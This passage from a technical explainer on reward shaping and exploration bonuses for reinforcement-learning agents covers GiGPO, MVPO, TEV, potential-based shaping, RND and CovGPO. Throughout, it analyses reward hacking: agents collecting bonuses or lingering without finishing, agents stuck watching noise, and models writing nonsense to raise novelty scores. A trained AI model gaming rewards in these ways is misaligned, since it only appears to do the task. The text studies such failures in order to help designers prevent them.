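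If all three rollouts fail, the returns at the anchor are equal and the extra term is zero. Zhou and Li found that early in training on WebShop, a simulated online shop, over 90% of steps had zero advantage under GRPO and about 65% did under GiGPO. GiGPO also depends on rollouts returning to the same state. This is more likely in a shop, which has a limited number of pages, than in coding, where two agents will rarely have identical files after a few turns.

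Zhou and Li's own method, MVPO, fills in the missing advantages with a progress score. It groups similar situations from different rollouts and scores each group by the milestones reached, the share of rollouts that later succeeded and how often agents looped. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, the milestones include seeing the right object and picking it up. MVPO estimates from the rollouts how much each milestone matters. Where an anchor has equal returns, an action's extra advantage is the change in this score. The score gets less weight as the agent's success rate rises. If success starts at 10%, the weight has halved by the time success reaches 55%.

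With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, MVPO's success rate was 4.4 percentage points higher than GiGPO's on ALFWorld and 5.3 points higher on WebShop. It reached 40% success on ALFWorld at step 52, compared with step 62 for GiGPO and step 73 for GRPO. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the final gains shrank to 1.1 and 2.7 points, possibly because a stronger model fails less often and leaves less to improve.

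Zhou and Li also report that the lowest-scoring situations led to success 34.6% of the time and the highest-scoring ones 94.5% of the time. Some of this agreement may arise because the score itself includes the success rate of rollouts that passed through the same kind of situation. MVPO does more than assign credit, because its milestones give the agent something to learn from even when every rollout has failed.

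### How step bonuses go wrong

A designer who has a progress score can make each turn's reward equal to the change in the score, whether positive or negative. The designer can also reward only increases, or give the current score as the reward at every turn. Suppose the score starts at 0 and, over four turns, goes to 0.3, 0.5, back to 0.3 and up to 0.5 again. The table compares this rollout with two shorter ones.

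| Progress scores, from a start of 0 | Pay every change | Pay only increases | Pay the score each turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.5 (stops there) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.3, 0.5, 0.3, 0.5 (goes back and forth) | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| 0.3, 1.0 (finishes the task) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

If the designer gives the agent its current score as a reward each turn, the agent that goes back and forth earns more than the one that finishes. Staying at 0.5 for all 40 turns would earn it even more, almost 20. Rewarding only increases in the score is safer but has a similar flaw, since each trip back and forth adds 0.2. After three trips, the agent has earned 1.1, more than the one that finished. If the designer also subtracts decreases, each step back removes as much reward as the next step forward adds, so the agent gains nothing by going back and forth.

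In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles.

Designers still make this mistake, and so do language models that write rewards for them. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to write reward functions for agents in simple grid worlds, where a typical task is to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. The two most common faults were reward flooding, in which the agent collects bonuses without completing the task, and misunderstanding the environment's data, such as what a field means. In one small world with lava to avoid, agents succeeded 64.4% of the time without any added reward, but only 38.2% with the model's first draft.

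In the same study, agents in a larger key-and-door world succeeded 2.3% of the time without a progress reward. Success rose to 97.6% with a reward that the language model had revised up to three times, using results from short trials and a list of common faults. Much of this improvement came from the list. When the first draft was written with the same information, the benefit of revising it varied by task and model, and none of the six comparisons was statistically reliable after correction for multiple tests.

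Wang and colleagues use a warning rule that they tested in grid worlds and on simulated robots, but not on language agents. If the average reward, including bonuses, is above 0.5 while fewer than 20% of attempts succeed, the agent may be collecting bonuses instead of finishing the task. The thresholds depend on the size of the bonuses, and the rule sometimes raises false alarms. They also note that rewarding each milestone only once stops the agent from collecting the same bonus repeatedly, but can still change which rollouts the agent prefers.

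### Potential-based shaping

Paying for changes has a version with a mathematical guarantee. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell considered an extra reward of the form

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $s$ is the state before an action, $s'$ is the state after it, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\Phi$ is any bounded score of a state, which they called a potential. They proved that adding F to the original reward does not change which policies are best. This method is potential-based shaping.

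The proof rests on a sum in which almost everything cancels. Over a rollout that goes from $s_0$ to $s_T$, the discounted extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The scores in between cancel because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the rollout never ends, the first term on the right shrinks to zero. If it does end, the designer has to set the final state's potential to zero. This leaves only $-\Phi(s_0)$, which the agent cannot influence.

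In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) apply the theorem to progress scores from a language model. They argue that, in this form, the scores can be wrong at every state without changing the best policy, and that bad scores can only slow learning. They tested this in an example with three states, where moving forward twice earns a reward of 1 and staying put brings a penalty of 0.1. All four potentials they tried left the best policy unchanged, including one with values 10 to 20 times as large as the reward.

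Two details can break the guarantee. The first is a nonzero potential in the final state. The example's published values show that it has one, which happens to do no harm with those four potentials. With a final potential of −10, however, moving forward would be worth 0.9 − 8.1 = −7.2 and staying put forever would be worth −1 (both before subtracting the same starting score), so the best policy would be never to finish.

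Hounwanou and colleagues have the language model divide a task into subgoals and score progress towards the current one. Their formula compares the states before and after an action under the same subgoal. When the agent completes a subgoal and receives the next, the score drops, but the formula doesn't subtract this drop from the reward. The agent in effect keeps a bonus for completing the subgoal, so the extra rewards no longer add up to a constant. Scoring the new state under the new subgoal would subtract the drop and make the sum constant again.

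The theorem covers which policy is best, but not how quickly an agent will find it. Hounwanou and colleagues leave it to later experiments to test whether their scores speed up learning.

### Why shaping does nothing for whole-rollout GRPO

Potential-based shaping has a catch for anyone who uses GRPO. With γ = 1 and a final potential of zero, the extra rewards in every rollout add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$. All rollouts of a task start from the same state, so each one's total reward changes by the same amount:

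$$R_i' = R_i - \Phi(s_0), \qquad \text{mean}(R') = \text{mean}(R) - \Phi(s_0).$$

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes the constant, and adding a constant does not change the standard deviation. If the bug-fixing task starts with a progress score of 0.2, rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0 become 0.8, −0.2, −0.2 and −0.2, but the advantages are still +1.73 and −0.58. If all four rollouts fail, all four totals are −0.2 and the group remains uninformative, however much progress each rollout made.

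In the earlier example, an agent that ends with a score of 0.5 has collected 0.5 in extra rewards. Setting the final potential to zero subtracts that 0.5, which protects the best policy but also removes the information that GRPO could have used.

Giving each turn its own return does not solve the problem. The return from turn $t$ on is then $R - \Phi(s_t)$, where $s_t$ is the state before the action. The agent's choice at turn $t$ can't affect $\Phi(s_t)$, so subtracting it works like a baseline, which can make updates less noisy but does not change them on average.

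Shaping is more useful with PPO. A new critic can't yet predict which states are promising, and the extra rewards provide an estimate immediately, much as if the critic's initial value estimates were the progress scores. A designer who wants to keep using GRPO has to let some of the progress count at the end of the rollout, which means giving up the guarantee.

### TEV: progress measured against a hidden solution

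Hu and colleagues, at Adobe Research and the University of California, Los Angeles, chose to give up the guarantee. They build each task backwards from its solution so that they can measure progress exactly. A program generates a complete, correct dataset, such as a shop's customers, products and transactions, and writes it to files. It then damages the files in known ways, for example by duplicating some records and deleting others. The agent has to repair the damaged files. Because the correct result of every stage of the repair is known, another program can score the agent's files after each turn.

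The shop task has nine checkpoints, including the structure of the database, its tables, the relations between them and the final summary. Each checkpoint has a weight and a score between 0 and 1. A checkpoint can't earn more credit than the weakest checkpoint it depends on. If the agent's transaction table scores 0.6, the relations built on it get at most 0.6, even if they are otherwise perfect. The progress score Φ is the weighted sum of these credits. It depends only on the state of the files, so the agent can do the work in any order and with any tools.

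The researchers built 1,170 tasks this way in seven areas, from software engineering to quantum computing. A task had to pass eight automatic checks before they admitted it:

- Fourteen known ways of cheating, such as handing in empty or copied files, all have to score 0.
- Φ has to lie between 0 and 1 for partly correct work, rise to 1 as a reference solution proceeds, and fall when the agent damages finished work.
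- The progress scorer, the final pass/fail check and the two reference solutions may not share any code.
- The two reference solutions have to produce identical files.
- Each part of the reward has to fall when someone damages the thing it is meant to measure.
- Rewriting a correct answer without changing its meaning must not affect the grade, and outdated results have to fail.
- At least six versions of the task, generated from different random seeds, have to differ from each other.
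- The task description and the agent's files may not reveal the solution.

These checks are much stricter than the before-and-after validation that most training collections use. But coding agents helped write the solutions, the scorers and the final checks, so these could share the same misunderstanding of the task. The fourteen cheats also include only those that someone thought of in advance.

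During training, the reward for a whole rollout is

$$R = \text{pass} + 0.25\,\Phi(s_T),$$

where "pass" is 1 if the agent submits its work and the work is completely correct, and 0 otherwise. The agent receives the progress part turn by turn, as changes in Φ. For each turn, the learner adds up the rewards from that turn to the end and subtracts the average of the same sum, at the same turn, over the whole group.

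To measure the difference, the researchers collected 24 groups of eight rollouts on versions of the shop task, half from an untrained 27-billion-parameter model and half from the trained one. None of the 192 rollouts passed, so the agent would have learned nothing from a sparse reward. But the progress scores differed within every group, with rollouts stopping at levels such as 0.05, 0.26, 0.69 and 0.90. One rollout repaired everything but ran out of room for text before submitting its work. Because the trained model also failed every time, these results show only that the reward can rank failures, not that learning from the ranking leads to success.

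#### The comparison with a sparse reward

The most relevant experiment trained several versions of the model Qwen3.5-9B on 264 of the easier tasks, each with a different reward. Each version then made five attempts at each of 18 long computing and mathematics tasks from the Agents' Last Exam benchmark. The score gives partial credit, but a task counts as solved only if everything is correct.

| Training reward | GPU-hours per training step | Mean score | Attempts that solved the task | Tasks solved at least once in five attempts |
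|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | – | 0.25 | 6% | 6% |
| Sparse: pass or fail only | 16.7 | 0.25 | 6% | 6% |
| Pass plus changes in progress (TEV) | 9.0 | 0.29 | 7% | 11% |
| The same, with one average for all turns | 10.9 | 0.28 | 6% | 6% |
| Pass plus the current score at every turn | 9.7 | 0.29 | 6% | 6% |

Training with the sparse reward did not improve on the untrained model. TEV's reward raised the mean score by 0.04, and each training step took 46% less GPU time than with the sparse reward. The saving makes sense because the learner resamples until it has eight informative groups, and it discards more groups when the reward is sparse.

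The evidence that intermediate rewards help the agent complete more tasks is much weaker than the evidence that they save GPU time. With 18 tasks, the increase from 6% to 11% means the agent solved two tasks at least once instead of one. The increase from 6% to 7% is about one extra success in 90 attempts. Each reward was also tested in only one training run.

The last row of the table matches the earlier arithmetic about lingering. Rewarding the agent with its current score at every turn gave the same mean score, but its attempts grew longer, and more of them ran out of room before the agent submitted anything. The attempts grew longer even though each action received credit only for the score immediately after it, which meant the agent could not directly benefit from collecting scores over many turns.

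Hu and colleagues also claim that the advantage over a sparse reward is larger for the 27-billion-parameter model, but their appendix reports no sparse-reward training run at that size. The closest evidence is the 192 failed rollouts, all on one type of task.

The larger model did improve with TEV's reward. It solved 16% of attempts on the same 18 tasks, up from 12%, and 10% on 18 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, up from 4%. But these gains are over the untrained model, so they reflect the combined effect of the new tasks and the new reward. The paper also reports that the trained model matches GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, two leading commercial models. All three solved five of 18 tasks at least once in five attempts, but the commercial models were well ahead on single attempts, at 28%.

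#### Why TEV and CANOPY disagree

Partial credit brought no benefit in CANOPY, whereas in TEV the sparse reward failed. The models' success rates before training probably explain much of this difference. CANOPY's model already completed more than a fifth of its test tasks before training. The untrained 27-billion-parameter model solved only 3.2% of TEV's tasks when given one attempt at each, and the 9-billion-parameter model is weaker, although it trained on easier tasks.

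Group size matters less here than Hu and colleagues' argument suggests. Their example uses groups of eight, but they trained with groups of 24. At a 5% success rate, only 29% of groups of 24 contain no success. The remaining difficulty comes mainly from tasks that the agent almost never solves. At a 0.3% success rate, 93% of groups of 24 contain no success.

### When partial progress pays better than success

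With TEV's reward, a rollout that passes earns 1.25 and one that fails earns at most 0.25, so any single rollout earns more by passing. But training improves the average reward over many rollouts, and an agent that passes less often can have a higher average if its failed rollouts earn more.

An agent that never passes but always reaches a progress score of 0.8 earns 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 per rollout. An agent that passes 10% of the time and makes no progress in its other rollouts averages 0.10 × 1.25 = 0.125. The first agent earns more even though it never completes the task. The second would have to pass more than 16% of the time to overtake it.

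Hu and colleagues acknowledge this and calculate how large the effect can be. If the weight on progress is λ, the reward can prefer the less successful agent only when the difference between their success rates is smaller than

$$\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda},$$

which is 20 percentage points for λ = 0.25. They argue that any harm would show up in their results, since they report strict pass rates. This is fair, but 20 points is a wide margin for an agent that succeeds 5% of the time, and designers add progress rewards mostly for such agents.

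A smaller weight narrows the margin. With λ = 0.05, the margin is just under 5 points, and in the example above the agent that sometimes passes would win, 0.105 to 0.04. Under ordinary GRPO, a smaller weight does not make the reward less useful in groups without a success, because normalizing within the group cancels the weight. The researchers did not try other values of λ, so a designer has little reason to copy 0.25.

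For the same reason, giving the progress score a small weight offers no protection in those groups. The progress score is the only reward there, so nothing corrects it if it measures the wrong thing. Hu and colleagues cite earlier work in which GRPO agents collapsed for this reason. Phasing out the progress reward once the agent begins to succeed, as MVPO does, limits later damage.

### Language-model scores as dense rewards

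TEV's method works only on tasks whose solution the designer can generate first. For other tasks, a language model can estimate progress. Kwok and colleagues tested this with LLM-as-a-Verifier, the grader that averages over possible scores instead of choosing one.

One experiment trained a robot-control model to complete a task with a ketchup bottle in a simulator. After each attempt, a language model that can process images used ten frames to estimate how far the robot had got. The training algorithm, which learns from stored attempts, added this score to the ordinary reward. Across a range of success rates, training with a sparse reward took about 1.8 times as many steps to reach the same level. Averaged over five runs, the final success rate was 76% with the added score and 69% with the sparse reward.

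The formula adds the score itself to the reward at every step, rather than the change in the score, so it has the weakness described above. By default, the researchers added the scores only to successful attempts. This stops the robot from getting extra reward by hovering near the goal without finishing, but a slow success can still get more total reward than a quick one.

The other experiment trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with GRPO. The grader compared the 16 answers to each problem, and its ranking added a small amount to the reward for a correct answer. The model reached the same accuracy in about 10% fewer training steps. Each answer received a single score for its reasoning, so the experiment tested partial credit rather than turn-level rewards. Kwok and colleagues leave training over many turns to future work, so there is no direct evidence yet that their scores help train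 an agent such as the bug-fixer.

They do offer indirect evidence, by measuring whether the score rises during a Terminal-Bench attempt. The rank correlation between step number and score, where 1 would mean that the score rose at every step, was 0.848 in successful attempts and 0.769 in failed ones. They take the first figure as a sign that the grader tracks progress. Some failed attempts do make progress, so their scores may also rise, though to a lower level. Even so, a counter that added 1 at each step would get a perfect correlation in both cases, so this measure can't show whether the score reflects progress or just the length of the attempt. If it mostly reflects length, rewarding changes in the score would reward the agent for continuing, whatever it did.

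### Checking step scores by replay

Critics, process reward models and language-model judges all predict how good a step was. Zhang's survey warns that these predictions are proxies for the step's real effect unless someone has compared them with what happens after that step, or after a different step in its place.

The most direct way to check a step's score is to replay the situation. The designer restores the environment to its state just before the step and runs the agent from there many times, with the original action in some runs and an alternative in the others. Everything else stays the same, including the agent and the final check. The difference in success rate between the two sets of runs is the effect of the step. If the score is good, high-scoring steps should raise the success rate more than low-scoring ones.

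How valuable a step looks depends on the alternative it is compared with. Opening the right file looks excellent compared with giving up, but unimportant if the agent would otherwise have opened the same file a turn later. Zhang therefore asks researchers to state which alternative they used, how the agent continued, and how it was scored.

Restoring the state takes more than feeding the earlier text back into the model, which restores the conversation but not the files, running programs or web sessions. Zhang recommends saying exactly what a replay restores, and running the same branch several times to see how much the results vary by chance.

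Records of past rollouts are no substitute. Zhang proves this with a small example, adapted here to an agent that manages a server. Suppose the server has a hidden fault half the time, and the agent happens to restart it every time the fault is present and never otherwise. The agent always succeeds. These records are consistent with a world in which restarting is necessary when there is a fault and harmless when there is none. They are equally consistent with a world in which restarting makes no difference when there is a fault and causes failure when there is none. Restarting raises the average chance of success by 50 percentage points in the first world and lowers it by 50 points in the second. A grader given only the records cannot determine which world is the real one.

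Replaying every step would take too many runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting that an action raises success from 5% to 15%, a designer needs about 140 runs of each branch. A realistic check covers a few dozen steps, some with high scores and some with low scores, and compares the average effect in the two groups. The designer should repeat the check during training, because the agent may learn to take steps that score well but achieve nothing.

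## Adding rewards for novelty when nothing succeeds

Progress rewards work only if the designer can define progress and the agent sometimes makes some. If the bug-fixing agent spends every rollout rereading the same three files, it never earns the milestone reward for reproducing the bug either. An intrinsic reward requires no knowledge of the task. It rewards the agent for reaching situations that are new to it, in the hope that one of them leads to success.

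At each turn $t$, the agent receives

$$r_t = e_t + \beta\, i_t,$$

where $e_t$ is the task reward, $i_t$ measures novelty and $\beta$ is a weight.

### Three ways to measure novelty

The simplest method keeps a table counting the agent's visits to each state and adds a bonus of $\beta/\sqrt{N(s)}$ to the reward, where $N(s)$ is the number of visits to state $s$. If $\beta$ is 0.05, the bonus is 0.05 on the first visit, 0.025 on the fourth and 0.005 on the hundredth.

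A table works only if the agent returns to exactly the same states, but in a video game most screens appear at most once. Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, describe a substitute called a pseudo-count. A density model learns how probable each screen is. If a screen's probability is $\rho$ before the model trains on it once more and $\rho'$ afterwards, its pseudo-count is $\rho/(\rho'-\rho)$. A screen whose probability rises by 1% therefore counts as visited about 100 times, and one whose probability doubles counts as visited once.

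A second method pays the agent for being surprised. Taïga and colleagues summarize the best-known version, the intrinsic curiosity module, which Deepak Pathak and colleagues introduced in 2017. It has three parts:

1. An encoder turns each observation $s$ into a list of numbers, its features $\phi(s)$.
2. An inverse model looks at the features before and after an action and guesses which action the agent took. Training it teaches the encoder to keep whatever helps with that guess, which is mostly what the agent's actions affect.
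3. A forward model takes the current features and the action, and predicts the next features, $\hat\phi(s_{t+1})$.

The bonus is the forward model's squared error, $\|\hat\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1})\|^2$. As the agent repeats an action in familiar surroundings, the prediction improves and the bonus shrinks.

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) introduced random network distillation (RND), which computes a novelty bonus from two networks without predicting the future. The target network has fixed random weights and turns each observation into a list of numbers. The predictor network learns to reproduce those numbers by training on the observations the agent has collected. The bonus is the squared difference between the two outputs. The predictor can match the target only on observations similar to those it has trained on. To test this, Burda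 and colleagues trained a predictor on images of handwritten zeros mixed with a varying number of images of another digit. The more examples of that digit it had seen, the smaller its error on new ones.

### Montezuma's Revenge and the other Atari games

Researchers developed these bonuses largely on Atari video games, particularly Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards can be hundreds of steps apart even for an expert. An agent that presses buttons at random finds the key in the first room once every few hundred thousand steps.

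With the RND bonus, Burda and colleagues' agent reached a mean score of 8,152, compared with 2,497 for the same algorithm (PPO) without a bonus and 4,753 for the average human. Agents that received only the bonus, without the game's score, still consistently found more than half of the first level's 24 rooms. Across five other games with rare rewards, RND did far better than plain PPO on two and about as well on another two. Neither agent found any positive reward on the fifth.

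The bonus also failed to produce long-range planning. The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has six doors but only four keys, and the agent must get through the two final doors to finish. It therefore has to leave some other doors closed, although opening them would earn an immediate reward. Burda and colleagues report that their agent rarely found this strategy.

Taïga and colleagues then tested how much of the reported progress came from the bonuses. They added several bonuses to the same learning algorithm, Rainbow, tuned each on Montezuma's Revenge and gave every agent 200 million frames of play. The bonuses clearly helped on Montezuma's Revenge, but on five of the six hard games they did no better than ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent takes a random action now and then. On easier games, pseudo-counts usually lowered the score, while RND and the curiosity module at best matched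 ε-greedy.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to RND because it left out other techniques from the original paper, and most of Burda and colleagues' runs used about ten times as many frames. Still, it shows that a result on one famous game poorly predicted results on the others.

An earlier failure suggests one reason a bonus can do harm. Stadie, Levine and Abbeel (2015), in *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models*, found that a prediction-error bonus lowered the score on the game Q\*bert. Their predictor could not adapt quickly to a dramatic change in the environment, so almost every state earned nearly the same bonus, which gave the agent little guidance on where to go.

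### When looking at noise pays better than the task

Suppose the bug-fixing agent can open a status page that shows a clock and a random tip, so that no two views are the same. If each new view adds 0.05 to the reward, refreshing the page for all 40 turns earns 2.0, twice the reward for fixing the bug.

GRPO would reinforce refreshing the page more than fixing the bug. In a group of four rollouts, one might fix the bug and see ten new things, for a total reward of 1.5. Another might refresh the page throughout and get 2.0, while the other two fail after seeing ten new things each and get 0.5 each. The advantages would be about +0.58 for the fix, +1.35 for the refreshing and −0.96 for each failure.

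Researchers call this the noisy-television problem, after a thought experiment in which a curious agent stops in front of a screen of static because it can never predict the next image. Burda and colleagues observed a version of it when they replaced RND with a bonus for errors in predicting the next observation. Their version of the game sometimes repeats the agent's last action at random, so an agent at the border between two rooms can't predict whether its next step will take it across. The agent learned to move back and forth over the border and scored 400, far below the agent with no bonus.

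RND avoids this problem. A coin toss remains unpredictable, but heads and tails both soon become familiar, so the RND bonus for seeing either disappears. The status page is harder because its text is new each time. RND stops rewarding it only if the predictor learns to treat all versions of the page alike.

There are several other remedies, each with a cost:

- Decay. The designer can lower β during training, but has to guess when the agent will no longer need the bonus. A count bonus decays without a schedule if the counter recognizes the page as the same state. Forty refreshes then pay about 0.56 in the first rollout, and about 0.06 once the agent has seen the page 1,000 times.
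- Clipping. If the bonus for a whole rollout can't exceed 0.25, refreshing earns at most 0.25. But as with TEV's progress reward, an agent that never fixes a bug can still earn more on average than one that sometimes does.
- Learned features. An encoder trained like the one in the curiosity module has little reason to represent a clock that the agent cannot influence. However, it would probably not help in the two-room case, where the unpredictable part is the agent's own movement, which such an encoder is trained to represent.
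- Learning progress. The designer can reward improvement in the prediction rather than the error. Noise then pays nothing, since no amount of practice makes it predictable. Burda and colleagues note that such measures take a lot of computation and are hard to scale.

The cap on a novelty bonus matters when successes are rare. *CDE* (2025) gives a language model a bonus for answers to which it assigns low probability, and caps it at a fixed fraction of the task reward's absolute value to keep the bonus from dominating. But if a failure earns 0, the cap for a failed answer is also 0, so the method adds nothing to a group in which every attempt fails. If a failure earns −1 instead, the cap is above zero and failed answers can receive different rewards.

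Even a bonus that ignores noise can attract an agent to dangerous states. Once Burda and colleagues' agent had collected the rewards it knew how to get, it often kept jumping over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates. They suggest that dangerous states remain novel because they are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's past experience. For an agent with access to a real server, the rare states include crashes and deleted files. A novelty bonus also lacks the guarantee of potential-based shaping, because it depends on the agent's past experience and not only on the current state.

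### What is new to a language model

An agent that reads text has no obvious list of states. If the learner compares observations as exact strings, a changed timestamp makes a familiar page count as new. In coding tasks, process IDs and running times in a test report have the same effect.

Bonuses for language models therefore define novelty in different ways. The token-level methods in Yang, Jiang and colleagues' survey treat improbable text as new. This takes little compute, but a model can raise its bonus by writing nonsense. CD-RLHF limits its bonus to tokens outside the few most likely ones, which does not solve that problem. Other methods score a whole attempt. MERCI estimates a pseudo-count for it and so penalizes repetition, while i-MENTOR gives its bonus only to incorrect attempts. Yang, Jiang and colleagues found no study that compares these methods on a shared benchmark, and they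 consider it an open question whether the scores measure meaningful novelty.

*Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) uses the model's own hidden states, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Its argument is that counts suit large decision spaces badly, while curiosity modules and RND require extra networks. The bonus comes from a standard tool for simpler decision problems, known as an elliptical bonus. In its usual form, it is

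$$\sqrt{\phi^\top \Sigma^{-1} \phi},$$

where $\phi$ is the vector for the new output and $\Sigma$ sums up the directions in which earlier vectors pointed. A vector in a rarely used direction gets a large bonus. If every state had a direction of its own, the formula would reduce to roughly $1/\sqrt{N}$, the count bonus. Two differently worded versions of the same page may have similar hidden states, so this approach could cope better with timestamps than string matching does.

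Rewarding novelty also conflicts with model grading. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses the RND error in the opposite way, keeping a language model away from unfamiliar outputs to reduce reward hacking. Rewarding novelty while a model grader decides success pushes the agent towards the kind of output on which nobody has validated the grader.

Pretraining gives a language model some of the guidance that an Atari agent has to get from a novelty bonus. The model knows that food may be in a fridge and that a bug report often names the faulty function, so it doesn't start by choosing actions at random. In ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, Qwen2.5 models with no training on the task complete 4.1% of tasks at 1.5 billion parameters and 14.8% at 7 billion.

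But pretraining also gives a model unhelpful habits. Yang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, examined 463 decisions by the smaller model. In 38.9% of them, its most probable action was one that changed nothing, such as looking around again or checking its inventory. Of the actions that did change something, 83.2% were outside the most probable group. An agent like this may fail because it rarely takes actions that change anything, and a novelty bonus can address that.

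### CovGPO: rewarding first visits only when a whole group fails

Yang, Cai and colleagues' method, CovGPO, leaves the reward alone whenever at least one rollout in a group earns something. If every rollout earns 0, it ranks them by coverage, the share of steps that led to an observation the agent had not yet seen in that rollout:

$$P_i = \frac{\text{steps of rollout } i \text{ that reach a new observation}}{\text{all steps of rollout } i}.$$

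The learner then turns these scores into advantages as GRPO does with rewards, and multiplies them by a weight.

The researchers illustrate this with four failed attempts to put a cooled tomato on a countertop, each ten steps long. The first cools the tomato but runs out of steps on the way to the countertop, and makes eight new observations. The second opens the fridge and then wanders, making five. The third goes back and forth between two rooms, so its view changes in nine steps, but it makes only two new observations. The fourth looks around repeatedly and makes one. With a weight of 1, their advantages are +1.46, +0.37, −0.73 and −1.10. A bonus for every change of view would have ranked the third attempt first.

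The weight is 0.3 multiplied by the share of comparison groups in the current batch whose scores are all zero. For the bug-fixing agent with groups of eight, 66% of groups fail completely at first, so the weight would start at about 0.2. It falls as the agent improves, without a schedule. Because the learner applies the weight after normalizing, it reduces the size of the update, unlike a small weight on a progress reward under ordinary GRPO.

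The experiments used groups of eight, with up to 50 steps in ALFWorld and 15 in WebShop, the simulated shop. The researchers added CovGPO to GRPO, GiGPO and HGPO, the last of which compares steps taken after the same history. The table gives success rates without and with CovGPO, most of them averaged over three training runs.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B model | WebShop, 1.5B model | ALFWorld, 7B model | WebShop, 7B model |
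|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.8 → 74.5% | 56.8 → 60.9% | 77.6 → 79.7% | 66.1 → 68.2% |
| GiGPO | 86.7 → 92.2% | 65.0 → 72.4% | 90.8 → 92.5% | 72.8 → 76.2% |
| HGPO | 92.8 → 95.7% | 71.5 → 75.7% | 95.4 → 95.7% | 78.5 → 79.7% |

All 12 comparisons favour CovGPO, by about 3 percentage points on average. Many of the gains are no larger than the variation between runs, but the two for GiGPO with the smaller model clearly exceed it. Those two are also slightly larger than the gains that MVPO, Zhou and Li's method, achieved over GiGPO on the same benchmarks with hand-chosen milestones. This suggests that a designer can get a similar benefit without defining progress, though it doesn't show that CovGPO is better, because the results come from separate studies.

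A version of DAPO that resamples, drawing new rollouts until the rewards differ, beat GRPO with CovGPO in all four settings. On ALFWorld with the smaller model, resampling scored 84.9% and GRPO with CovGPO scored 74.5%. Resampling needed many extra rollouts, whereas CovGPO reuses the agent's existing ones. GiGPO with CovGPO beat resampling in all four settings.

#### The bonus that never switches off

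Yang, Cai and colleagues also tried adding the coverage bonus to every group. With GRPO on ALFWorld, this lowered success from 72.8% with no bonus to 68.3%. In the other three comparisons, it was also worse than the conditional version but still better than no bonus. They use two rollouts to explain how the bonus conflicts with the task reward. One succeeds in five steps with a coverage of 0.4, while the other wanders for ten steps and fails with a coverage of 0.6. A bonus that is always on favours the failed rollout.

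#### Does coverage measure progress?

Higher coverage in a failed rollout apparently doesn't predict later success, or predicts it only weakly. The researchers took 246 pairs of failed rollouts, each pair from the same group, and let the agent continue each rollout for 25 more steps. The rollouts with higher coverage then succeeded 4.47% of the time and those with lower coverage 3.25%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

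But coverage does more than break ties. When the researchers replaced it with random numbers, GiGPO's success rate on ALFWorld fell to 77.3%, below the 86.7% it reached on its own. Coverage most likely helps because it discourages repetition and so makes the agent try more things, even though it doesn't measure which failure came closest to success.

This also limits what the method can achieve. Suppose a task requires two correct steps in a row. A failed rollout that takes the first step and then stands still has more coverage than one that never moves. Rewarding that rollout also reinforces standing still at the second step, where the agent most needs to move. Yang, Cai and colleagues use a two-step example like this to prove that coverage alone does not guarantee that the agent ever succeeds.

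With GiGPO, the same weakness affects single steps, because each step gets credit for the coverage of its whole rollout. If one agent arrives at a cupboard after seeing eight new things and does nothing, and another arrives after seeing five and opens it, doing nothing gets the higher advantage.

The method is also sensitive to the weight of the bonus. Raising the weight from 0.3 to 0.5 cut GiGPO's success rate on ALFWorld from 92.2% to 78.3%. A weight of 0.7 gave 83.6%, also worse than no bonus, but 1.0 gave 91.4%. Each figure averages five runs, so chance is unlikely to explain the differences, and the researchers don't explain them. They call 0.3 a robust default, but it makes sense to test several values in a different environment.

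CovGPO compares observations as exact strings, which suits ALFWorld and WebShop because their text is fairly uniform. For the bug-fixing agent, nearly every command prints something slightly different, so most rollouts would have a coverage close to 1. The designer would have to remove timestamps and similar details first, or count something more stable, such as the files opened and the kinds of error seen. Even then, an agent that browses the whole repository and never edits anything would get the highest coverage. Yang, Cai and colleagues acknowledge this danger and rely on the bonus switching off before the agent gets that far, but it stays on if no rollout ever succeeds.

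### Rewards for confidence

Some rewards that researchers call intrinsic are based on a model's confidence in its answer, or on whether the answer matches those from its other attempts, rather than on novelty. INTUITOR, described in Yang, Jiang and colleagues' survey, trains a model using only its own confidence as the reward. Unlike a novelty bonus, which encourages a model to try something new, a confidence reward reinforces the answers it already favours.

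The gains from such rewards are limited. Suppose a model answers each question ten times, and an answer earns 1 if it matches the most common one. If six of the ten answers agree, training moves the other four towards that answer, whether or not it is correct. Accuracy can therefore rise only to about the share of questions whose most common answer was correct before training. Once all ten answers agree, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing more from that question under GRPO. A reward for certainty can keep changing the model even then, because the model can still raise it by writing more predictable text.

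DACE, another method in the survey, partly addresses this by rewarding certainty on easy problems and penalizing it on hard ones. It requires an estimate of how hard each problem is for the model.

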